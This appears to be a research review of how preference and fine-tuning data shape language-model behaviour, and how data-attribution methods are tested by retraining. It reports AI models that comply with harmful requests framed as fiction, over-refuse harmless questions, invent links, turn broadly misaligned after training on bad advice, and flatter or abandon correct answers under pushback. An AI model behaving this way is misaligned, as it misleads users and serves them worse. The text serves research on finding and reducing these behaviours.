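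The description revealed groups of pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, explains that many of these requests use a fictional or hypothetical setting as an excuse. DPO did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and it had the same effect on two OLMo 3 models and a 70B Llama model. The earlier comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints also showed the unsafe rate rising during preference training. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, which was a welcome change.

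Bhalla and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the unwanted part. One is filtering the data, and the other is reward shaping, which keeps the pairs but subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward implied by DPO. Only reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across the models without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning what the removed pairs teach, but increasing the weight on the shaping term can make the model more cautious than it was before DPO.

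In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found a similar pattern in the values expressed by the 7B OLMo 3 Instruct model. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from the data alone by taking dot products between pair vectors and value directions, with a rank correlation of 0.741. *Where do LLM values come from*, another account of research on this question, describes its results on predicting value changes as "somewhat inconclusive", so the approach's success may depend on details of the method.

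Some of the groups that Bhalla and colleagues found were too odd for anyone to have thought of testing them in advance. In one, described by Ai2 (2026), the prompts asked for fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the nearby fish, and DPO made the model more likely to write it. Another group taught the model to add links to its answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Preventing such changes was harder than predicting them. The team tried to suppress four such narrow behaviours, and all four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

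DPO still strengthened the model's tendency to write questionable fan fiction after the team removed the matching preference pairs. They then searched the SFT data and found a much larger group of similar examples. The model had probably learned to write such stories during SFT, and other preference pairs that reward fan fiction in general may have been enough to elicit the behaviour.

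## Testing a ranking by changing the data and retraining

Bhalla's team had to remove the matching preference pairs and retrain to learn that those pairs were not the main source of the fan fiction. An attribution score predicts what would happen if the training data were different, so the most direct way to check it is to change the data and retrain. A retraining test does this with the examples a method has picked, then compares the result with that of making the same change to random examples.

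### How to run the test

Suppose a developer has ranked Tülu 3's SFT conversations by how much they contribute to over-refusal and wants to know whether deleting the top 10,000 would reduce it. Each step below guards against a particular mistake.

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint and present the examples in the same order. Otherwise a lucky order can look like an effect of the data. A deleted example should leave a gap in its batch, because closing the gap moves every later example into a different batch.
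2. Decide in advance how many examples to change and how. A developer who tries six cut-offs and keeps the best one will often find an effect in pure noise.
3. Make the same change to equally many random examples. Rewriting any 10,000 responses as refusals teaches a model to refuse, whatever the quality of the ranking. For refusal, a second control is useful, because only about 12% of the Tülu 3 mix concerns safety or non-compliance. Deleting 10,000 random refusals shows whether the ranking does more than recognise a refusal.
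4. Repeat everything over several seeds. All the conditions share one data order within a seed, and the order changes from seed to seed. This prevents the developer from mistaking a peculiarity of one run for a general effect.
5. Keep the number of training steps comparable. Deleting a fifth of the data also shortens the run by a fifth, and a model that trains for less time learns less of everything. Repeating some of the remaining examples makes up the difference.
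6. Measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the ranking, and measure side effects too. A filter can otherwise pass the test by suiting a few familiar prompts, or by producing a model that refuses everything.
7. Evaluate several checkpoints. A measurement at the end can't distinguish a change that never had an effect from one whose effect later training erased.

Testing three conditions (original data, selected examples and random examples) with 12 seeds each takes 36 runs. Lambert's team needed six hours for SFT of the 8B Tülu model. At that rate, doing the 36 runs one after another would take nine days on 32 processors.

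### Some bad advice does more harm than other bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this kind of test on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. Most of their experiments start from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B.

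To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil or what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled ten answers to each question, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of the answers from before fine-tuning as aligned.

The team used the same scores to build the behaviour query, weighting the gradient of each answer by its score minus the average for that question. If two answers about the burning oil score 8 and 2, their weights are +3 and −3, so the query contrasts good and bad answers. The team then ranked the training examples at the last checkpoint, using either EK-FAC or the cosine similarity of gradients. The two methods gave similar results.

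The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the career advice, ranked by either EK-FAC or WildGuard, the moderation classifier. Each condition had 12 runs, one for each combination of four starting seeds and three data orders.

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
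| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

A five-point effect would be easy to miss in a single run. With 440 answers per run, sampling alone gives the misalignment rate a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two runs a standard error of about 3.4 points. Twelve runs per condition reduce the standard error of the difference to about one point, not counting variation between the trained models.

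Removing the least influential fifth of the examples made the model worse, even though they were all bad advice. These examples tend to be milder. One recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential examples tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study only outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. The milder examples probably dilute the effect of the others. But obvious wrongness only partly explains an example's influence. A judge model's ratings of qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did.

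The number of training steps greatly affected the results when the team trained on very small subsets, but hardly affected them when the team removed a fifth of the data. One per cent of the dataset is 59 examples, which fill fewer than four batches. The learning rate in the standard recipe takes ten steps to reach its peak, so a single pass over so few examples ended before then, and it produced little misalignment. When the team repeated the examples until the run was as long as usual, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, and the least influential 1% produced almost none. Without the longer runs, the team might have concluded that 59 examples are too few to misalign a model.

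Removing the top or bottom of a ranking gives little evidence about the order in between, so Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal bands by influence and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to fall with influence across the whole ranking, though not at every step.

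The ranking partly measures how well an example teaches bad advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Some of the reduction in broad misalignment may therefore come from weaker learning of the narrow task.

To compare EK-FAC with the WildGuard classifier on more equal terms, the team mixed bad and good advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The fifth of the examples that WildGuard rated worst was all bad advice, while about 4% of EK-FAC's top fifth was good advice. Even so, removing EK-FAC's top fifth led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's. The difference was clearer in the original datasets, where every example was bad and WildGuard's ranking reflected only its degree of confidence.

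Influence rankings also differ between models. Rankings from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had smaller effects than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. A developer who ranks data with a substitute model should therefore expect a weaker result.

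The main rankings used the same questions as the evaluation, which could have inflated their results, but rankings built from half the questions worked about as well. All these figures come from finished models, so they don't show when during training the influential examples had their effect.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of their changes to the data throughout training. They mainly studied abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false premise. They trained four base models with 1 to 7 billion weights on the same 64,000 examples from a version of the Tülu 3 SFT mix, in the same order. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, using 300 suitable abstentions as the query, and took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. Training on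 the top examples should make abstention more likely, and training on the bottom examples should make it less likely.

Deleting the top examples should therefore reduce abstention, and doubling their weight in the loss should increase it. Making the same changes to the bottom examples should have the opposite effects. Neither change worked reliably in any of the four models. The effects were unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using larger weights or selecting more examples did not consistently produce larger effects. Rosser and Lee had similar trouble when they tried to filter behaviours out of OLMo 3.

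Luo's team then kept the prompts of the same 1,600 examples and replaced the responses with short, varied abstentions. The 7B OLMo 2 model had abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. That rate rose to 50% when the team rewrote random examples, 60% when it rewrote the top examples and 63% when it rewrote the bottom ones. More of the model's abstentions were mistaken, but its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at about 70%. Rewriting more examples strengthened the effect.

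They repeated the experiment for safety refusals in the same model. The table gives the scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. The score with the original data was 0.792.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Top of ranking (favours refusal) | Bottom of ranking (opposes refusal) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as agreement | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
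| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

The ranking clearly helped to strengthen refusal, since rewriting random examples as refusals hardly changed the score. The evidence that it helped to reduce refusal is weaker. Rewriting random examples as agreement lowered the score to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the top examples did, so most of that fall came from the new responses rather than the selection. The selection made more difference on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the score was 0.416 after rewriting the top examples and 0.631 after rewriting random ones.

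Turning the top examples into refusals also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, compared with 0.504 when random examples were changed instead. Luo and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to their broad query, which covered many kinds of harmful request.

The size of this drawback is uncertain, because the XSTest score also fell to 0.252 when the responses in the top examples were replaced with agreement. If the score reflected only over-refusal, making the model more compliant should have raised it. One possible reason for the fall is that the replacement responses were stock statements of willingness that didn't answer the request. A model that learns to promise help without giving any may do badly on harmless questions too. The score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, by contrast,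 rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the responses were replaced with refusals.

### Why rewriting asks a different question

An influence score concerns the response that is already in the dataset. Let s be the predicted effect of training on that response, and r the predicted effect of training on its replacement. For small changes, the three interventions should change the behaviour as follows:

- Deleting the example changes it by −s.
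- Doubling its weight changes it by +s.
- Rewriting the response changes it by r − s.

If s is 0.2 and r is 3, deletion should lower refusal by 0.2 and rewriting should raise it by 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. Only the 0.2 comes from the original score. A successful rewrite shows that the prompt is a good place to teach refusal, but it doesn't show that the original response taught the model to refuse.

The two are still connected, because a response with a large positive or negative score affects weights that matter for the behaviour, and another response to the same prompt will probably affect many of the same weights. In support of this, Luo's team found that selecting examples by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, also worked well for rewriting. Selecting them with a probe for unanswerable questions worked less well when the new responses were abstentions, probably because many of the top-ranked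 examples already contained an abstention and rewriting them changed little.

Even two changes that leave an example's response unaltered can rank the examples differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a small classifier of clothing photographs, for which they could calculate effects exactly. They found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them and by the effect of giving them extra weight produced increasingly different results as the extra weight grew. The ranking by the effect of one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking by the effect on where the model's weights would eventually settle. A score can therefore fail a retraining test because it is inaccurate, or because it accurately predicts the effect of a different change from the one tested.

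This can't fully explain the scores' poor results in Luo's experiment, since deletion and extra weight come closest to what an influence function estimates. But the test had little power to detect a small effect. In the study of bad advice, removing 20% of a dataset devoted to a single behaviour moved the misalignment rate by five points. If the effect were proportional to the share removed, deleting 2.5% would move it by about 0.6 points, which would be too small to detect without many seeds. Luo and colleagues used one data order throughout and reported a range of variation only for their random selections. Their results show that deletion is a weak way to change a model at this scale, but they don't establish how accurate the scores were.

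When the team rewrote the top examples as abstentions, abstention often rose sharply early in training and then gradually fell back, whereas the effect of rewriting the bottom examples tended to build up and was still growing late in training. In Gemma 3 4B, rewriting the top examples had the larger effect at the end. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling cannot explain the pattern. The early rise may fade because later examples with unchanged responses counteract it, but the team did not test this. Measuring only the finished models would have underestimated the effect of rewriting the top examples.

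The refusal experiment covers only the early part of SFT, when the model's average safety score was still improving, so it doesn't show whether the rise to 0.880 would have lasted.

### The linear datamodeling score

A retraining test checks one planned change. To compare attribution methods in general, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined as a measure of how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets. The calculation has four steps:

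1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output on a query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, then average it over many queries.

Suppose four training examples have influence scores of 4 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and −2 for D. A and B are near-identical refusals. There are six subsets of two examples.

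| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual refusal rate | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 72% | 1 | 3 |
| A, C | 5 | 80% | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| A, D | 2 | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | 55% | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | −1 | 40% | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and an unrelated one about 0. The method's only mistake is to predict the highest effect for A and B together. It adds their scores, but the second refusal has little further effect once the model has learned from the first.

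Adding up individual scores can miss such interactions completely. Suppose a model learns to refuse only if its data contain at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. By symmetry all four examples deserve the same score, so the predicted effect is the same for every pair. Yet four of the six pairs produce refusals, while A with B and C with D do not. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that quite different group effects can lead to the same individual scores, and the LDS cannot distinguish between those effects.

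Randomness in training also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the ordinary correlation, and the rank correlation behaves similarly:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The estimated λ is 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. On the image classifier, a method with a true correlation of 0.8 would have a measured correlation of 0.38 with one run per subset and 0.62 with five. On GPT-2, it would have 0.68 with one run and 0.77 with five. Differences in LDS between tasks can therefore reflect training noise more than differences between the methods.

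An evaluation with five runs for each of the 100 subsets that Bae and colleagues used takes 500 training runs. Training the 8B Tülu model 500 times, on half of the SFT data each time, would take about two months on the original 32 processors. Vary and colleagues showed how to estimate the noise and correct for it, which gave the accuracy of a standard evaluation with five runs per subset using two to five times fewer runs, though that is still a lot of training for a chat model.

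Random subsets have a further drawback for tracing refusals, because all the resulting models would train on nearly the same number of them. A random half of the Tülu 3 SFT mix would contain about 55,000 of its 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples, and this number would typically vary by only about 160 from one half to another. A high LDS would show that the scores predict the effects of small variations around that level, but a developer who plans to delete the top 10,000 refusals needs to predict the effect of a much larger change.

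### Finding bad data and finding causes

A test that takes less compute is to plant known bad examples and check whether a method can find them. In *DATE-LM*, for each of three sources of unsafe data, Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 97 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and ranked all the examples. In a second version, they also added 66 to 121 examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, but a developer would want to keep them.

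The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for the 8B Llama 3.1 model. This area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others and about 0.01 for a random ranking.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

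The attribution methods often mistook refusals for unsafe examples, while the classifier was hardly affected. Anyone using these methods to clean a safety dataset may therefore delete the examples that keep the model safe.

These results also depended on the queries, which were labelled unsafe examples held out from training. When the researchers instead used unsafe answers the model had written itself, the score for LESS on one dataset fell from 0.724 to 0.006 with a 1-billion-weight model. The team that studied bad advice used the model's own answers successfully, perhaps because it contrasted good answers with bad ones.

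Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained without the added refusals. The table shows the percentage of the retrained 8B model's answers that a judge placed in the worst of five categories.

| Data removed | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| 30 chosen by activation similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
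| 30 chosen by WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| 30 chosen by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| All the unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Activation similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but in all three cases, removing the examples it selected helped less than removing those LESS selected. But these numbers are noisy. All three filters did better on ToxicChat than removing all the unsafe data, which is hard to explain except by chance. The researchers averaged over five sets of answers but report no random removals or repeated training runs. The XSTest figures are all multiples of two, as they would be for ten prompts answered five times each.

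The last row also shows that the planted examples explain little of the behaviour. Without them, the model still gave the worst kind of answer to 32–62% of the prompts. Including them raised that share by only 9, 24 and 4 percentage points in the three tests, so even a perfect detector of these examples would miss the source of most of the unsafe answers.

A label describes what an example contains, but the example's influence depends on what the model would have learned without it. Jiao and colleagues tested whether methods could find the training texts that supported a fact. For the 8B model, keyword search found 87% of them and LESS found only 4%. They then removed the ten texts that each method ranked highest for each fact and retrained the model. It still gave the correct fact 39% of the time without the keyword search texts and 29% without the LESS texts. The texts chosen by LESS had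 more influence on the model, although few of them stated the fact.

Tests that score a method by how many known sources it finds can also penalise it when sources repeat one another. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, EK-FAC found 70% of the source documents when each invented fact had one document and 45% when each had 50. Part of that drop may occur because each repeated document has less influence.

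### What carries over to preference pairs

All these experiments changed data for imitation or classification, and the safety results come from SFT. The retraining procedure also works for DPO, where every run uses the SFT checkpoint as both the starting point and the frozen reference model. The closest existing results are for OLMo 2, where removing the highest-ranked pairs or swapping their labels reduced harmful compliance.

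A test that swaps preference labels needs more than a random control. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20–40% of human preference data is noisy. If 30% of the labels are wrong, swapping the labels on 1,000 random pairs corrects about 300 and spoils about 700. This damages the control model, which makes swapping the selected pairs look better by comparison. A developer should also compare the swap with a run on the unmodified data and a run with the selected pairs removed.

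Deleting a few DPO pairs may have even less effect than deleting SFT examples, because the remaining pairs compensate. If some of the pairs that teach a refusal are removed, the model learns the refusal more slowly, so the remaining pairs keep a higher weight for longer. A researcher could easily conclude, especially from a single run, that the deleted pairs had no effect when they did.

When the query is itself a set of preference pairs, the influence formula in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) weights those pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so a query pair the model has already learned counts for little. Suppose 90 of 100 query pairs have a weight of 0.02 and the other ten have a weight of 0.9. Those ten supply 83% of the total weight, so the ranking mostly reflects the cases the model still gets wrong. If some of the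 ten are mislabelled, the method will favour training pairs that teach the mistake. Scoring the query by the log-likelihood of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, without the DPO weight, avoids this concentration.

Rewriting preference data is likely to have strong effects too, but stock refusals would be a poor choice. DPO rewards any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so a model could quickly increase the margin by learning the stock wording. The pair's weight would then shrink before the model had learned which requests to refuse. A better test would use refusals written for each prompt, paired with compliant answers of similar length.

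If the developer uses PPO instead of DPO, they have to retrain the reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning for every run. The order of the preference pairs and prompts can stay fixed, but the language model generates the answers it is trained on, so the training data will differ between runs after the first update. The developer then needs more seeds to distinguish the effect of the changed pairs from chance.

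## Tracing sycophancy

Researchers need to know which training stage to search before they can rank examples by their influence on sycophancy and test the ranking, but they disagree about which stage that is. The older view is that sycophancy comes from preference data. If people like being agreed with, they will tend to choose agreeable responses, and a model trained on their choices will learn to agree.

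### Why researchers blamed preference data

The best-known evidence for this view is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, they also found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. Myra Cheng and colleagues later found that, in four datasets, preferred responses were slightly more often sycophantic than rejected ones. These findings don't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from rewarding such responses. According to Yang's team, many later papers repeated the explanation without testing earlier training stages.

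A failed product update seemed to confirm this. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its shorter post from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

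The incident makes it plausible that training on user approval can make a commercial model more flattering, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined.

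The checks before release failed to catch the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and its trials with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery, these trials will favour a flattering model. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

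### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Yang's team tested the older view on three open pipelines: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights from the company Hugging Face. After each stage, they ran the three sycophancy tests described at the start on the checkpoint: SycEval for pushback against correct answers, Perez for stated opinions and ELEPHANT for personal advice. All scores are percentages.

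| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
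| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four are the OLMo 3 results. The fourth and largest increase was for Tülu 3 on the Perez test, and it came mainly from questions about philosophy. On those questions, agreement with the user hardly changed during SFT, then rose from 77.2% to 90.4% during preference training.

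The largest late increase, an 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's Perez score, happened during reinforcement learning, not during training on preference pairs. The public data for the reinforcement learning stage contain prompts and rewards but no responses, so Yang's team could not look for the source.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the importance of later stages because it is measured from zero. Chance on the Perez test is about 50%, and measured from there, Tülu 3's score after SFT was 83% of its score after preference training.

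A high score after SFT also doesn't mean that SFT taught the behaviour. All three base models abandoned correct answers more often than their SFT versions did. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% during mid-training, then rose to 53.4% during SFT. The evidence that SFT contributes to sycophancy is clearest for personal advice. Among coherent responses to open-ended questions, the OLMo 3 base model emotionally validated the user 47% of the time and the SFT model 84%, compared with 19% for people answering the same questions.

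These results provide little evidence about human preferences, because AI judges or fixed rules picked the preferred responses for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference mixture and added pairs built from model responses. The study therefore tests whether preference training on largely machine-made labels adds sycophancy. Human preferences could also have influenced the models through SFT responses written by other models, which had usually gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

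### What a sycophancy direction picks up

Yang's team built a probe for sycophancy from 450 questions in the Perez set to look for the data responsible. Each question had two lettered answers, one of which matched the user's opinion. The probe is the average difference in activations between the matching letter and the other one. The team then projected samples of the training data onto the probe.

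SFT and preference data had similar average projections, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were SFT datasets. The models also trained on more SFT examples than preference pairs, from 7 times as many for Tülu 3 to 43 times as many for SmolLM3. The researchers take this as a sign that models are most exposed to sycophancy during SFT, but they say that projections do not establish causes.

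Several findings support that warning. For OLMo 3, three of the top four datasets contain mathematics or code. A typical example from the first is a word problem in which a farmer, Mr. Johnson, weighs his cows. One of Tülu 3's top four is CoCoNot, which teaches models when not to comply. The researchers noticed that high-scoring text often mentions named people and uses words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the probe may respond partly to a cheerful, personal style. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations at the layer used for scoring also did not make the model measurably more sycophantic, although subtracting it made the model less sycophantic.

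Comparing average projections also ignores the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is what DPO learns from. The chosen responses projected higher in all three pipelines, so by this measure the preference data do favour the direction. For SFT data, a better measure would subtract the projection of the model's own answer from that of the training response, as in the persona vectors method.

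### When human raters reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* examines human choices directly, using Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH data and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. To separate justified agreement from sycophancy, a grading model first assesses whether the user's claim is valid, then rates each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time.

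For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. In the HH data, those shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, and the rest were ties, so the gap was 10.6 points.

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
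| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people should prefer a response that accepts a true claim. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, whereas in the HH data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

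The raters had different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, HH's crowdworkers played the role of a user, and Community Alignment was designed to collect diverse values. The prompts and responses also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone.

Even rewarding a model for agreeing with true claims could teach it to agree without checking. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs reward agreeing with a true claim and ten reward correcting a false one. A model that always agrees would satisfy 90 of them. The study doesn't show whether models learn to do this, because it didn't train any on the three datasets.

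The 40 reinforcement learning runs mentioned earlier trained models on rewards from AI judges. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views. After 1,000 steps, models trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that suppressed it and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between emphasis and suppression was only 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so an early checkpoint would have shown almost no effect. The 20 values were chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random values produced gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's rubric can add sycophancy without any human rater, but it does not measure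 how often this happens in practice.

### How neutral pairs pass on sycophancy

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of preference training in OLMo 3, one of the models Yang's team tested. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in it answered correctly. A simulated user then pushed back with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed, none of which named another answer. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

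The preference data for this version of OLMo 3 come mainly from two sources of about 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Repeating DPO on each source separately raised the switching rate to 38.1% with the Qwen3 pairs and 21.1% with the judged pairs.

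Qwen3-32B switched only 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The trained model, or student, became far more sycophantic than either model that wrote its data, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as that from the full DPO stage. Six other methods that learn from good and bad responses had at least as large an effect as DPO, although some of the resulting models often failed to give a readable answer.

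The DPO objective suggests why the contrast matters so much. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is:

reward of response y = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models would write y. This reward is high for anything C writes much more often than R, even if C seldom writes it. In an idealised case, β is 1, training runs to completion and the pairs include this kind of pushback. DPO then multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by p_C/p_R and rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio is 13.6/0.6, or about 23, for switching and 86.4/99.4, or 0.87, for standing firm. A model that switched 12.5% of the time before training would switch 79% of the time afterwards. The real student ended far below that, but the calculation shows how it could switch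 more often than both teachers.

Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 students on responses that different pairs of models wrote to the same prompts. The table shows six of the students. The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's switching rate to the rejected model's.

| Chosen model and its rate | Rejected model and its rate | Log ratio | Student's rate |
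|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, 5.3% | Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Across all the students, the log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 rows, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and choosing its responses made the student more sycophantic, so the effect doesn't simply follow from preferring the more capable model. The ratio also matters more than the level. OLMo 2 7B switches more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but it had a much smaller effect as the chosen model.

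The fourth row doesn't fit the pattern, because Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet the student's rate nearly doubled from its starting level of 12.5%. Some other difference between the two models must have contributed. The last row also needs caution, because training the student to prefer the weakest model's responses made it less capable overall. Its accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because it often gave no readable answer.

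A second test used Tülu 3, whose switching rate was 11.4% after SFT and fell to 7.0% after its official preference training. The researchers kept the prompts, replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and repeated DPO. This time the rate rose to 27.0%. Preference training therefore reduced this kind of sycophancy or more than doubled it, depending on which models wrote the responses.

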